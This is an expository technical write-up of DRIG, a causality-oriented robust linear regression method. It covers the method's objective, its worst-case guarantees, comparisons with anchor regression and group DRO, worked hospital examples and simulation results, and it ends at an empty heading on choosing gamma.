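# DRIG: robust prediction from general interventions, by Xinwei Shen, Peter Bühlmann and Armeen Taeb

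## The problem, anchor regression and the DRIG method

DRIG (distributional robustness via invariant gradients) is a linear regression method for data from several sources, such as different places or experiments. Bühlmann, Shen and Taeb (2025) present it in *Causality-oriented robustness*, published in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*. The method is meant for prediction in a new place or experiment that differs from all the training sources. It uses the differences among those sources as a guide to how future data may differ. A tuning parameter, γ (gamma), sets how much larger the future differences may be than the observed ones.

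### Prediction in an unfamiliar hospital

Suppose an analyst has patient records from four hospitals and wants to predict the level of a liver enzyme from drug doses, age and laboratory values. The p inputs are the covariates X, and the enzyme level is the response Y. Each hospital is an environment, meaning a source of data with its own joint distribution of X and Y. A fifth hospital will use the model, and its patients and prescribing habits differ from those of the first four. Such a difference between the training data and the data the model is later used on is called a distribution shift.

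Ordinary least squares (OLS) on the pooled records gives the linear model with the lowest mean squared error (MSE), the average squared gap between prediction and outcome, across the four hospitals taken together. That is a sensible target if the fifth hospital resembles a mixture of the other four. Otherwise the analyst has to say what the fifth might look like, usually by writing down a set of possible test distributions. For any vector of coefficients b, the worst-case risk is the largest MSE over that set, and the robust choice is the b that makes this largest error as small as possible:

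minimise over b the maximum, over all P in the set, of E_P[(Y − bᵀX)²]

The answer depends heavily on the set. Many methods of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) include every distribution within a chosen distance of the training data. The set then contains plausible hospitals, where doctors prescribe larger doses, but also implausible ones, where the drug has the opposite effect on the liver. To include a large change in dosing, the analyst has to increase the distance, which also adds more implausible hospitals. Protecting against shifts that nobody expects makes the model less accurate than it need be. These methods also don't use the differences between the four training hospitals. A variant called group DRO does use them, by minimising the largest error among the training environments, but it can't be adjusted for shifts stronger than those in the data.

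Causal modelling offers another way to choose the set. Suppose the only covariate, X, is a drug dose whose direct effect on the enzyme level is 2. Illness severity raises both but was not recorded, so it is a latent confounder. In the first hospital, suppose the dose has variance 1, the enzyme level is twice the dose plus noise of variance 1, and severity produces a covariance of 0.5 between the dose and the noise. Least squares gives a slope of 2.5, because patients on higher doses also tend to be sicker, and its MSE is 0.75. The causal slope of 2 leaves out this association and has an MSE of 1.

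Suppose doctors in a new hospital vary their doses more, for reasons unrelated to the patients, and the variance of the dose rises by s. The causal slope still has an MSE of 1, whatever s is. The least-squares slope has an MSE of 0.75 + 0.25s, which is better for s below 1 and much worse for large s (3.25 at s = 10). A purely causal model is therefore a good choice under large shifts in X, but it predicts worse than least squares under mild shifts, where the confounded association still helps prediction. Most real hospitals probably fall between these cases. The causal slope's error also stops being constant when a shift affects the response directly, and the data are often insufficient to estimate the causal slope.

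### A causal model with changing noise

DRIG rests on a linear structural causal model, a set of equations that give each variable as a linear function of its direct causes plus noise. For environment e the model is

(Xᵉ, Yᵉ) = B (Xᵉ, Yᵉ) + εᵉ

where the superscript is a label and not a power. The matrix B holds the direct effects of the variables on one another. Its last row contains the causal parameter β, the direct effects of the covariates on the response, so that Yᵉ = βᵀXᵉ plus the response's own noise. Some covariates may themselves be effects of Y. Latent confounders do not appear as separate variables; they show up as correlations among the components of the noise vector εᵉ.

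B is the same in every environment, and only the distribution of the noise varies. An intervention here is a change to the noise entering one or more equations. One hospital may give higher doses on average (a shift in mean), another may have more variable doses (a shift in variance), and a third may tend to prescribe two drugs together (a shift in correlation). The second-moment matrix of the noise, Sᵉ = E[εᵉεᵉᵀ], reflects all three. The test environment follows the same equations with a new noise vector v, and a method minimises the worst-case risk over a set of v called the perturbation class.

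Solving the equations for X and Y turns the prediction error into a weighted sum of noise terms:

Yᵉ − bᵀXᵉ = wᵀεᵉ, and therefore E[(Yᵉ − bᵀXᵉ)²] = wᵀSᵉw

The weights w depend on b and B but not on the environment, so if a fixed model predicts worse in one hospital than in another, the whole difference comes from Sᵉ. This identity makes the method tractable, but the assumption behind it, that B is the same in every environment, is also the method's main limitation. If the drug acts differently on patients in the fifth hospital, B has changed, and the model no longer describes that hospital.

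### Invariance and anchor regression

Peter Bühlmann had already studied how to learn from such differences. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2020), the printed version of his 2018 Neyman Lecture, treated causality as a problem of risk minimisation with a matching notion of robustness. Invariance links causality to robustness. It means that some feature of the relation between X and Y stays the same while conditions change. Heterogeneous data make it possible to estimate what is invariant, since a relation that differs between two hospitals, for example, is not. An earlier method (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2016) searched for sets of covariates given which the response has the same distribution in every environment. Latent confounders generally destroy that kind of invariance, and the later methods look for weaker kinds.

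Anchor regression, which Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen, Bühlmann and Peters published in 2021, is one of these and the direct ancestor of DRIG. It uses an observed external variable A, the anchor, which influences the system without the system influencing it. The anchor can be continuous, such as calendar time, or it can simply be the label of the hospital. Write r = Y − bᵀX for the prediction error and P_A r for the part of it that the anchor explains. For hospital labels, that part is the average error in each hospital. Anchor regression minimises

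E[(r − P_A r)²] + γ E[(P_A r)²]

The first term is the variation in error within hospitals. The second penalizes average errors that differ from zero. If a model overpredicts the enzyme by 3 units on average in one hospital and underpredicts it by 3 in another, the penalty is large. A γ above 1 gives these average errors more weight than they have in ordinary regression, because they would be larger in a hospital whose average lies further out in the same direction.

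At γ = 1, the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error, so the method is pooled OLS. At γ = 0, it leaves out everything the anchor explains. As γ goes to infinity, it approaches instrumental-variable regression, a standard econometric technique for estimating causal effects when there are latent confounders.

The penalty depends only on averages. If a second hospital has the same average dose as the first but a dose variance of 4 instead of 1, the average error is zero in both hospitals for every slope, so the penalty vanishes and γ has no effect. Yet the data from the two hospitals still contain information about the confounding, because separate regressions give a slope of 2.5 in the first and 2.125 in the second.

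### The DRIG objective

DRIG replaces the penalty on average errors with a penalty on excess squared errors. It starts from a reference environment, with index 0, whose noise is the smallest. In a gene experiment this would typically be the untreated cells, hence the name "observational" environment. The exact condition is that wᵀS⁰w ≤ wᵀSᵉw for every vector w and every environment e, which means that the reference noise is no larger than any other in any direction. With weights ωᵉ that are not negative and sum to one over all training environments, the objective is

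L_γ(b) = E[(Y⁰ − bᵀX⁰)²] + γ Σₑ ωᵉ { E[(Yᵉ − bᵀXᵉ)²] − E[(Y⁰ − bᵀX⁰)²] }

The first term is the error in the reference environment. Each difference in braces is how much larger the same model's error is in environment e, and the condition on the reference noise ensures that none of these differences is negative. A large γ therefore favours coefficients whose error rises little from the least noisy environment to the noisier ones. For any γ ≥ 0, the minimiser of L_γ also minimises the worst-case risk over a class of perturbations that grows with γ.

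At γ = 0 only the reference error remains, so DRIG is OLS on the reference environment alone (observational OLS). At γ = 1 the reference error cancels and leaves the pooled error, a weighted average over the environments, so DRIG is pooled OLS. The objective equals γ times the pooled error plus (1 − γ) times the reference error, so the reference error has a negative weight when γ is above 1. Subtracting it lets DRIG protect against shifts beyond those observed. As γ goes to infinity the excess error dominates, and under suitable conditions on the interventions the solution is the causal parameter.

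Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives the solution in closed form:

b_γ = (E[X⁰X⁰ᵀ] + γΔx)⁻¹ (E[X⁰Y⁰] + γΔxy)

Δx = Σₑ ωᵉ (E[XᵉXᵉᵀ] − E[X⁰X⁰ᵀ]) and Δxy = Σₑ ωᵉ (E[XᵉYᵉ] − E[X⁰Y⁰])

The DRIG estimator has the same form as ordinary least squares, which multiplies the inverse of E[XXᵀ] by E[XY], but it replaces these moments with extrapolated ones. The extrapolation follows the line from the moments of the reference environment to those of the pooled data, reaching the pooled moments at γ = 1 and going five times as far at γ = 5. The computation requires only one matrix of second moments from each environment and the solution of one linear system.

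In the example with two hospitals and equal weights, Δx is 1.5 and Δxy is 3, so the slope is (2.5 + 3γ) / (1 + 1.5γ). The table gives the slope for four values of γ and the MSE in a new hospital whose dose variance exceeds the first hospital's by 0, 10 or 30. In the second training hospital, the excess is 3.

| γ | Slope | MSE, excess 0 | MSE, excess 10 | MSE, excess 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (observational OLS) | 2.50 | 0.75 | 3.25 | 8.25 |
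| 1 (pooled OLS) | 2.20 | 0.84 | 1.24 | 2.04 |
| 5 | 2.06 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 1.05 |
| infinity (causal slope) | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With γ = 5, the model predicts better than the causal slope until the excess variance reaches 16, more than five times the excess in the training data, and is only slightly worse at 30. Anchor regression stays at the pooled slope of 2.20 for any positive γ because the averages do not differ. The example favors DRIG in one respect, since the new hospital differs from the first in the same direction as the second did. DRIG might do worse if the shift were in a covariate that never varied between the training hospitals.

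With real data, sample averages replace the expectations. For environment e, with nₑ records, the error is (1/nₑ) Σᵢ (Yᵢᵉ − bᵀXᵢᵉ)². The sample objective in the March 2025 preprint has a second square around the loss. This is evidently a mistake, since the preprint's proof that the sample objective is convex uses the plain average squared error.

### Invariant gradients

The name of the method comes from what happens to the penalty when γ is large. The gradient of the squared error with respect to b, the vector of its slopes in each coefficient, is −2E[Xᵉ(Yᵉ − bᵀXᵉ)] in environment e. It measures how strongly the prediction errors still go together with the covariates. A coefficient vector satisfies gradient invariance if the weighted average of these gradients over all training environments equals the gradient in the reference environment:

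Σₑ ωᵉ E[Xᵉ(Yᵉ − bᵀXᵉ)] = E[X⁰(Y⁰ − bᵀX⁰)], or equivalently Δx b = Δxy

This is also the condition that minimizes the DRIG penalty. A finite γ moves the solution towards gradient invariance without enforcing it. As γ tends to infinity, the condition holds exactly, and if several vectors b satisfy it, DRIG selects the one with the smallest error in the reference environment.

Gradient invariance requires the average product of dose and error to be the same in both hospitals, but not necessarily zero. In the two-hospital example, this average is 0.5 − (b − 2) in the first hospital and 0.5 − 4(b − 2) in the second. The two are equal only at the causal slope, b = 2, where both are 0.5. This confounded association stays in the errors, whereas ordinary least squares would make the average product zero and absorb the effect of severity into the slope.

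A stricter version requires the gradient to be the same in every environment. Rothenhäusler, Bühlmann and Meinshausen used it in 2019 for the causal Dantzig, an estimator of causal effects from two environments. DRIG gives the same estimate with two environments and infinite γ. With three or more environments, DRIG is less strict, because deviations in one environment can offset those in another. The causal Dantzig also has no equivalent of a finite γ, so it cannot balance prediction under mild shifts with protection against strong ones.

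### Equality under shifts in the mean

When environments differ only in their averages, DRIG and anchor regression have the same objective. Let εᵉ = ε⁰ + μᵉ, where μᵉ is a fixed vector and ε⁰ has mean zero. The prediction error in environment e is then wᵀε⁰ + wᵀμᵉ, and three lines suffice:

Squared error in environment e: E[(wᵀε⁰)²] + (wᵀμᵉ)²

Anchor regression (variance within environments plus γ times the squared averages): E[(wᵀε⁰)²] + γ Σₑ ωᵉ (wᵀμᵉ)²

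DRIG (reference error plus γ times the excess errors): E[(wᵀε⁰)²] + γ Σₑ ωᵉ (wᵀμᵉ)²

The equality holds only if the anchor weights match the ωᵉ, so that each environment is weighted by its probability. When variances or correlations also shift, the excess error contains terms that the squared averages do not include, so the two methods differ. DRIG thus generalises anchor regression for environments with discrete labels. For continuous anchors such as time, the 2025 preprint adds a second penalty with its own tuning parameter.

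### From additive to noise interventions

Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb posted the first version in July 2023 under the title *Causality-oriented robustness: exploiting general additive interventions*. The March 2025 revision changed "additive" to "noise" in the title, and the journal version adds "in linear structural causal models". One online index, which lists Bühlmann as first author, added the journal version on 3 September 2025.

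The new word reflects a wider model. In the 2023 model, the noise in each environment was a common part ε plus an intervention δᵉ, which could be random and so could change variances as well as means. The 2025 model drops this decomposition and lets the whole noise vector εᵉ have a different distribution in each environment. For example, a hospital may then rescale the existing variation in doses instead of only adding to it.

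The revision also relaxes the need for a single quietest environment. Its general objective replaces the reference error with the smallest error among the training environments, recomputed for each b:

minₑ E[(Yᵉ − bᵀXᵉ)²] + γ Σₑ ωᵉ { E[(Yᵉ − bᵀXᵉ)²] − minₑ E[(Yᵉ − bᵀXᵉ)²] }

If a reference environment exists, it attains the minimum for every b, and the formula reduces to the earlier one. If there is no reference environment, the environment that attains the minimum may change with b, and the closed form no longer applies directly. The 2023 text left a nonlinear version to future work, and one appeared in 2025 with simulations but no robustness theorem.

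The variants that use a sample from the test environment also changed. In 2023, DRIG-A had a matrix of tuning parameters in place of the single γ. In the 2025 text, that method is called DRIG-A+, and DRIG-A is a simpler method that estimates a separate weight for each training environment. The 2025 text also adds a second real dataset, of intensive-care records, to the single-cell gene expression data used in 2023.

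## What is proved about DRIG, and under which assumptions

DRIG's main guarantee for the linear model is exact. Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb prove in Theorem 3 that the coefficients that minimise the DRIG objective also minimise the worst-case risk over an explicit set of test distributions. The training environments and γ determine this set.

### From the prediction error to the worst case

In the test environment, where the noise vector is v, the prediction error is wᵀv, a weighted sum of noise terms with the same weights w as in training. The MSE is therefore wᵀE[vvᵀ]w, which depends on the distribution of v only through its second moments.

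Suppose v can be any noise whose second-moment matrix is at most a fixed matrix M, meaning that uᵀE[vvᵀ]u ≤ uᵀMu for every vector u. Setting u = w gives an MSE of at most wᵀMw. Noise with E[vvᵀ] = M reaches this bound, so the worst-case risk is wᵀMw.

Finally, each error in the DRIG objective equals wᵀSᵉw for its environment, which gives

L_γ(b) = wᵀM_γw, with M_γ = S⁰ + γ Σₑ ωᵉ (Sᵉ − S⁰)

For every b, the DRIG objective equals the worst-case risk over test noise with second moments at most M_γ. If the second moments of the test noise equal M_γ, no linear model predicts better than DRIG.

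In the earlier two-hospital example, the dose variance is higher by 3 in the second hospital, which has a weight of one half, so M_γ allows an excess variance of up to 1.5γ. At γ = 5, the guarantee covers any excess up to 7.5, with a worst-case MSE of 0.97. The proof does not require the data to identify causal effects. It also allows interventions on the response and on latent confounders, if they stay within M_γ.

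### Strength and direction

The matrix M_γ is S⁰ + γU, where S⁰ is fixed and U = Σₑ ωᵉ(Sᵉ − S⁰) is the average excess noise. In a direction u, the guarantee covers test noise up to uᵀS⁰u + γuᵀUu. If uᵀUu is zero, this limit stays at the level of the reference environment however large γ is. The directions that γ controls make up the column space of U, the set of all linear combinations of its columns.

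In an example adapted from the paper, the two covariates are the doses of drugs A and B, and a reference hospital and a second hospital have equal weights. The second hospital gives every patient one extra unit of each drug, which is a pure shift in means. The block of U for the two doses then has 0.5 in all four entries, and its column space is a line along which both doses rise or fall together. If a new hospital gives one unit more of A and one unit less of B, the doses shift at right angles to this line, and no value of γ protects against that shift.

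If the second hospital instead varies the two doses independently, adding a variance of 1 to each, U is half the identity matrix and DRIG protects against shifts in any direction in the plane. If the second hospital varies only drug A, the protection again covers one line, and covering the whole plane requires a third hospital that varies drug B.

### What the other methods protect against

The same argument gives a perturbation class for each of the other methods. In the table, μᵉ is the mean of the noise in environment e.

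| Method | Upper limit on the second moments of the test noise | Role of γ |
|---|---|---|
| Observational OLS | S⁰ | none |
| Pooled OLS | Σₑ ωᵉSᵉ | none |
| Group DRO | Sᵐ, if environment m has the largest noise in every direction | none |
| Anchor regression | Σₑ ωᵉ(Sᵉ + (γ − 1)μᵉμᵉᵀ) | scales shifts in means |
| DRIG | S⁰ + γ Σₑ ωᵉ(Sᵉ − S⁰) | scales all second moments |
| Causal parameter | none on the covariates, a finite limit on the response | none |

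Pooled OLS covers the average training environment, but not necessarily every one. In the two-hospital example, it allows an excess variance of 1.5, while the second hospital has 3. Group DRO covers the full 3 and gives a slope of 2.125, the same as DRIG at γ = 2. If no single environment has the largest noise in every direction, group DRO's perturbation class is unclear.

For additive interventions and γ of at least 1, the class of shifts that anchor regression protects against lies inside the class for DRIG at the same γ. Protection reduces accuracy under mild shifts, so a larger class is not better in itself. The more important difference is the number of dimensions in which each method can strengthen protection. With two environments, anchor regression can do so in at most two dimensions, while DRIG can do so in all p + 1 if the second environment is noisier in every direction. When interventions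 are not additive, the anchor regression class may not lie inside the DRIG class, for example if an experiment moves the mean of a variable and reduces the variance around it.

No intervention on the covariates can increase the error of the causal parameter β, but for any other b, a strong enough intervention makes the error arbitrarily large. The limit on the response noise is necessary because without it every b has an infinite worst-case risk.

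### When a large γ recovers the causal parameter

As γ tends to infinity, the DRIG solution satisfies gradient invariance, Δx b = Δxy. Substituting Yᵉ = βᵀXᵉ + ε_Yᵉ, where ε_Yᵉ is the noise of the response, gives

Δxy = Δx β + d, with d = Σₑ ωᵉ (E[Xᵉε_Yᵉ] − E[X⁰ε_Y⁰])

If Δx is invertible, the limit is therefore

b_∞ = β + Δx⁻¹d

This is the bias formula of Theorem 4 in simpler notation, and it gives two requirements for recovering β. The training interventions must move the covariates in every direction, so that Δx is invertible, and the association between the covariates and the response noise must not change on average, so that d is zero. Confounding alone does not cause bias, because a constant association cancels in the difference. If no intervention acts on the response or the latent confounders, d is zero.

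Two environments can meet the first requirement if one of them adds independent variation to all p covariates, because Δx is then invertible. Anchor regression uses only means, and each environment contributes one vector of means, so it needs at least p environments. With 30 drugs, anchor regression needs at least 30 hospitals, while DRIG can use two if there is a hospital that varies all the drugs at once.

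The second requirement is harder to verify. Suppose patients in the second hospital also differ more in illness severity, which raises the covariance between the dose and the response noise from 0.5 to 0.8. The dose variance rises by 3 as before. The bias is then 0.3/3 = 0.1, so the slope tends to 2.1 instead of 2. If the dose variance had risen by 30, the bias would be 0.01. Bühlmann and colleagues prove more generally that the bias shrinks as interventions on the covariates become strong relative to those on the response and the latent confounders. Their result assumes many covariates and comparatively few latent confounders, each of which affects many variables weakly.

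Interventions on the response cause bias mainly when the response affects some of the covariates. For example, if the enzyme level affects a laboratory value used as a covariate, extra noise in the enzyme level changes d. If the response affects none of the covariates and the interventions on it are independent of the other interventions, DRIG still recovers β. The worst-case risk still grows without limit as γ increases, because no linear model can predict arbitrarily strong noise in the response.

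When some covariates never vary between environments, recovery is partial. If the covariates are independent, the interventions on them are too, and none reaches the response or the confounders, each coefficient is

bᵢ = βᵢ + cᵢ / (vᵢ + γuᵢ)

Here cᵢ is the confounded association between covariate i and the response noise, vᵢ is the covariate's mean square in the reference environment, and uᵢ is the average excess over vᵢ. As γ grows, a coefficient tends to its causal value if its covariate received an intervention (uᵢ > 0). If there is no confounding (cᵢ = 0), it equals the causal value for every γ. Otherwise it stays at the least-squares value for every γ. Theorem 3 holds in all these cases, so DRIG can be robust even when its coefficients are not causal.

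Latent confounding breaks the invariance of the response's distribution. It also breaks the invariance of the best regression coefficients, which invariant risk minimisation, a machine learning method, relies on. In the two-hospital example, the separate regressions give different slopes. The causal slope has the same MSE in both hospitals, so invariance of the risk holds despite confounding, but it fails once interventions change the variance of the response noise. Gradient invariance can hold even then, under the conditions on d.

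### Linearity and fixed coefficients

Every step of the proof of Theorem 3 uses linearity, because the prediction error must be a fixed combination of noise terms. So the guarantee does not carry over to the nonlinear version.

The assumption of fixed causal coefficients is difficult to test on the training data. For any B with I − B invertible, some noise vectors reproduce the second moments of every environment exactly. The assumption matters because it gives a reason to expect the second moments in a new hospital to stay within the limit.

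Suppose the drug's effect in the new hospital is 1.5 instead of 2, and the dose has an excess variance of 10. The causal slope from the training data then has an MSE of 3.25, compared with 1.00 if the effect had stayed at 2. For DRIG with γ = 5, the MSE is 3.88 instead of 0.98. The change in effect is mathematically equivalent to response noise that depends on the dose. Neither training hospital had excess noise of this kind, so increasing γ would not extend DRIG's guarantee to cover it.

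### Training data without a reference environment

The condition on the reference environment can be tested, because it holds for the noise exactly when it holds for the second-moment matrices of the observed variables. It may often fail outside controlled experiments. For example, a hospital with a strict dosing protocol could have the smallest variance in doses but the most varied patients, and then no hospital would qualify as the reference.

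Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb relax the condition by dividing the environments into a quiet group and the rest. In every direction, each quiet environment must be no noisier than any environment outside the group, and no noisier than the weighted average of all environments. The quiet environments don't have to be ordered by noise among themselves. The general DRIG objective is then convex for γ ≥ 1, so gradient descent can find its minimum.

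Theorem 8 extends the robustness guarantee to some of these cases. Suppose the DRIG solution is computed with one quiet environment as the reference. If that environment has the smallest error in the quiet group at the solution, the solution also minimises the general objective, and the guarantee of Theorem 3 holds with this environment in place of environment 0. As printed, the theorem also requires the reference to be the quiet environment whose version of the objective has the lowest minimum. "Lowest" is probably a slip for "highest", because for γ above 1 the printed conditions can hold together only if the minima are equal.

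As a numerical check, the same team generated 10,000 random cases with three environments, nine covariates and γ = 4. None had a reference environment, and all were constructed to satisfy the first condition, the division into two groups. The team counted 3,480 cases that met all the conditions of Theorem 8, presumably in the corrected form, so the exact guarantee covers about a third of them. Real data may not satisfy even the first condition.

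In other cases, if the noise matrices meet further conditions, DRIG's worst-case risk exceeds the best achievable by at most a constant times γκ, where κ measures how far the quietest environment is from being a true reference. κ is small when the quiet environments are nearly alike. The bound weakens as γ grows, which is when protection against strong shifts matters most.

### Estimation from finite samples

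The results so far assume exact second moments. With samples, and with Gaussian noise for simplicity, the distance between the estimated and the exact DRIG coefficients is at most of order

√(p / n_min)

with high probability, where n_min is the number of records in the smallest environment. The result requires γ ≥ 1 and sufficiently large samples. Four times as many records in the smallest hospital halve the bound, while more records in the largest hospital do not improve it.

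The constants in front of the rate are large, so the rate is a poor guide to the sample size needed in practice. They also depend on γ, because the bound divides by the smallest eigenvalue of the average excess in the observed second moments plus 1/γ times the reference moments. In directions where the environments do not differ, only the 1/γ term remains, and it vanishes as γ increases. The bound on the error of the estimated worst-case risk has an additional factor of γ.

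### Shifts in directions unseen in training

Theorem 3 gives no added protection in directions where the training environments did not vary. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, study how much robustness any method can achieve in those directions. Their model is linear, with shifts in the covariates only. The test shifts combine movement along directions seen in training with movement of strength γ′ along unseen ones.

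The training data identify the causal parameter only along the seen directions. Suppose only the dosing of drug A varied in training, and the regression slope for drug B is 2.5. That slope could come from a direct effect of 2.5 with no confounding, or from a direct effect of −1 with strong confounding. If a new hospital changes its dosing of drug B, the prediction error depends on which is true. The training data therefore only partly determine the worst-case risk.

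To obtain a finite answer, Kostin and colleagues assume a limit on the size of the causal parameter. This leaves a maximum size C_ker for the part that the data do not identify. Over all causal parameters that fit the training data, the largest risk of a model b is

γ′(C_ker + ‖Rᵀb‖)² + terms without γ′

where Rᵀb is the part of b that lies along the unseen test directions. The risk grows linearly with γ′ for every method, but the rate depends on b. DRIG is optimal in the limit of very small unseen shifts. Above a threshold, the best model sets Rᵀb to zero and ignores those directions. If C_ker is 3 and DRIG gives drug B a coefficient of 2.5, the worst-case risk rises by 30.25 for each unit of γ′, compared with 9 for a coefficient of zero. This worst case is pessimistic, since it supposes that the true effect is as large as the limit permits and opposite in sign to the fitted coefficient.

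They found a similar pattern in single-cell gene data, across 28 prediction problems with three covariates each. Each training set combined unperturbed cells with cells from a knockout of one covariate gene. DRIG and anchor regression predicted best when the test cells came from that same knockout. When the test data included knockouts of other covariates, both did worse than OLS. This design puts DRIG at a disadvantage because only one of the three covariates received an intervention in training, but many real datasets may be just as limited. An analyst who has covariates from the new hospital, even without outcomes, can at least check whether they vary in new directions.

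### Rare shifts

A method can also protect too little against a shift that is present in the training data. Londschien (2026), in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, describes this problem for anchor regression, whose penalty averages the squared mean errors over environments. In one example, environments with 90% of the weight have shifts of size 1 along one covariate, and the remaining 10% have shifts of size 3 along another. The average squared shift is 0.9 in both directions. Covering the rare shift, whose square is 9, requires γ = 10, which also expands the protection along the first covariate, where the training shifts only had size 1.

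The proposed remedy replaces the average with the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean over the worst fraction α of environments. With α = 0.1, γ = 1 is enough for the rare shift. Londschien also fitted both methods to about six million New York taxi trips from July 2019, grouped by pickup zone, and tested them on trips from April 2020. At a similar average error, the CVaR version had lower errors in the worst tenth of zones. However, its estimates can vary more from sample to sample because the penalty depends on fewer environments.

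Londschien does not discuss DRIG, but the formula for M_γ implies the same weakness. DRIG averages the excess noise with weights ωᵉ, so it is guaranteed to cover an environment of weight ω only when γ is at least 1/ω. If all hospitals have equal weight and only one in ten varies a drug, covering that hospital takes γ = 10. Equal weights keep a hospital from counting less because it has few patients, but they do not help when few hospitals have the shift. In that case, an analyst who knows which hospitals matter can raise their weights.

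Averaging also has an advantage over group DRO. If one hospital differs only in having noisier enzyme measurements, and the enzyme affects none of the covariates, the extra noise adds a constant to the DRIG objective and leaves the coefficients unchanged. Group DRO may instead fit the model to that hospital because its error is the largest.

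## Tests on simulated data and the choice of γ

On simulated data, the researcher knows the true causal coefficients and can choose the strength of the test shift. The smallest example from Bühlmann and colleagues has one covariate and two training environments, and one can solve it exactly in a few lines of algebra.

### A shift in the covariate alone

In Example 1, the response is Y = 2X + ε_Y in every environment, and X = ε_X in the reference environment. Both noise terms have variance 1, and confounding gives them a correlation of 0.5. The second environment adds an independent shift to X with mean 0.5 and variance 1, so the shift has a mean square of 1.25. The two training environments have equal weights. In the test environment, the shift has a mean square of 1.25α, which is α times its value in training.

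A model with slope b makes the error ε_Y − (b − 2)X, which gives

MSE = 1 − (b − 2) + (b − 2)²(1 + 1.25α)

The slope with the lowest test error and the DRIG slope are

b_best = 2 + 0.5 / (1 + 1.25α) and b_γ = 2 + 0.5 / (1 + 0.625γ)

The two are equal when γ = 2α, with the factor of 2 arising because the shifted environment has weight one half. The paper plots the errors but doesn't list them, so I calculated the numbers in the table from its specification.

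| Method | Slope | MSE, α = 0 | MSE, α = 2.5 | MSE, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observational OLS | 2.50 | 0.75 | 1.53 | 3.88 |
| Pooled OLS | 2.31 | 0.79 | 1.08 | 1.97 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 5 | 2.24 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 1.51 |
| Group DRO | 2.22 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 1.44 |
| DRIG, γ = 5 | 2.12 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 1.08 |
| Causal parameter | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

DRIG with γ = 5 is the best possible linear model at α = 2.5 and has lower error than the causal slope up to α = 5.8. Under weak shifts, anchor regression has lower error than DRIG until α reaches about 1.4, and group DRO is optimal at α = 1 because the test shift then matches the second training environment.

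Setting γ too low raises the error more than setting it too high in this example. At α = 10, the best γ is 20, with an MSE of 0.98. Raising γ to 80 adds only 0.01 to the error, while lowering it to 5 adds 0.10. An analyst who is unsure of the shift should therefore choose a larger γ here, although this advice depends on the response receiving no shift.

The gap between DRIG and anchor regression in the table is partly due to the different scales of γ in the two methods. With only one covariate, both methods move the slope from 2.31 towards 2, and anchor regression reaches DRIG's 2.12 at γ = 21. In a variant of the example, Shen and colleagues reduce the mean of the training shift from 0.5 to 0.1. Anchor regression at γ = 5 then has nearly the same slope as pooled OLS, 2.33, whereas DRIG's is 2.14. Anchor regression would need γ = 405 to match DRIG's slope, and with real samples a γ that large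 would also magnify the sampling error in the means.

### A shift in the response as well

Example 2 adds a small shift to the response. In the second training environment, this shift has mean 0.1 and variance 0.05, and its covariance with the shift in X is 0.1. The test shift has α/2 times the second moments of the training shift, so the best γ is α rather than 2α.

At α = 10, the MSE is about 1.10 for DRIG with γ = 5, 1.18 for group DRO, 1.24 for anchor regression, 1.30 for the causal parameter, 1.32 for pooled OLS and 1.86 for observational OLS. The causal slope's error now grows with the shift in Y. The causal slope also doesn't account for the tendency of X and Y to shift together, which makes a slope above 2 predict better. The best slope at this strength is 2.17, and DRIG's is 2.21.

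This advantage depends on the test shift being an exact multiple of the training shift. Suppose the test shift kept its size but moved X and Y in opposite directions, so that the mean product of the two shifts was negative. DRIG's MSE at α = 10 would then be 1.73, while the causal parameter's would remain 1.30. Theorem 3 does not cover this case, because the test noise lies outside the class that DRIG protects against.

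### Ten covariates and random causal graphs

A larger simulation has ten covariates, a randomly generated causal graph and 10,000 records from each of four training environments, one observational and three interventional. Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb test each model on 20 new environments and record its worst error. They repeat this for 50 draws of the training samples. In one version the interventions affect only the covariates, and in the other they also affect the response and the latent confounders. The training interventions have strength 10, and the test interventions range in strength α from 1 to 100.

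Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb set γ for DRIG and anchor regression first to 10, then to the "oracle" value, which gives the lowest error in each test environment. An analyst could not know the oracle value in practice, but it shows how well a method could do with perfect tuning. DRIG had lower worst-case errors than anchor regression under both schemes, so its advantage here is not due only to the scale of γ. The oracle γ rose steadily with α, as the theory predicts. The causal parameter had a constant error when only the covariates shifted, but a much higher error than the other methods when everything shifted.

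The simulation design helps DRIG in several ways. The random means and the random matrices used to build the covariances have only positive entries, so the noise terms tend to rise and fall together in both training and test data. In the average covariance matrix, this common direction has about thirty times the variance of any other. The test shifts therefore resemble enlarged training shifts. If they were exact multiples, γ = 10 would be the best choice at α = 75, so the fixed value suits strong shifts. All covariates also vary in training, so the simulations do not test shifts in unseen directions, which Kostin and colleagues studied. The 50 repetitions use the same training distributions, so they measure sampling error but give little information about how the ranking would vary from one causal graph to another.

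### Nonlinear models

The DRIG objective needs only a model's errors in each environment, so it also works with nonlinear models. Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb test this with a hidden variable Z that follows Example 2. The analyst observes only X, which is either the cube root of Z or the softplus log(1 + exp(Z)), which is close to 0 for very negative Z and close to Z for large Z. All methods fit a cubic polynomial in X, except for one linear version of DRIG.

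Nonlinear DRIG with γ = 5 had the lowest errors in both cases. Linear DRIG came reasonably close for softplus, which a straight line approximates well, but did much worse for the cube root. The cube-root case is an easy test because Z = X³, so the cubic polynomial contains the correct model and nonlinear DRIG is just linear DRIG applied to X, X² and X³. The softplus case is more informative because a cubic is only approximately right there, but it still has only one covariate.

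Sola, Bühlmann and Shen (2025) give a robustness guarantee for the nonlinear case in *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning*. A neural network learns features in which the causal relations are linear, and DRIG then fits a linear model to those features. Like Theorem 3, the guarantee covers shifts of limited strength, but it requires the learned features to equal the true ones up to an invertible linear map and a constant.

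*Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2026) also allows nonlinear models. It combines DRIG with a penalty on models whose squared error varies with the predicted value, such as one that is accurate for low predictions and inaccurate for high ones. The penalty protects against changes in the distribution of X that leave the relation between X and Y intact. It has its own tuning parameter, λ, so the analyst has to choose both γ and λ.

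### Choosing γ without test data

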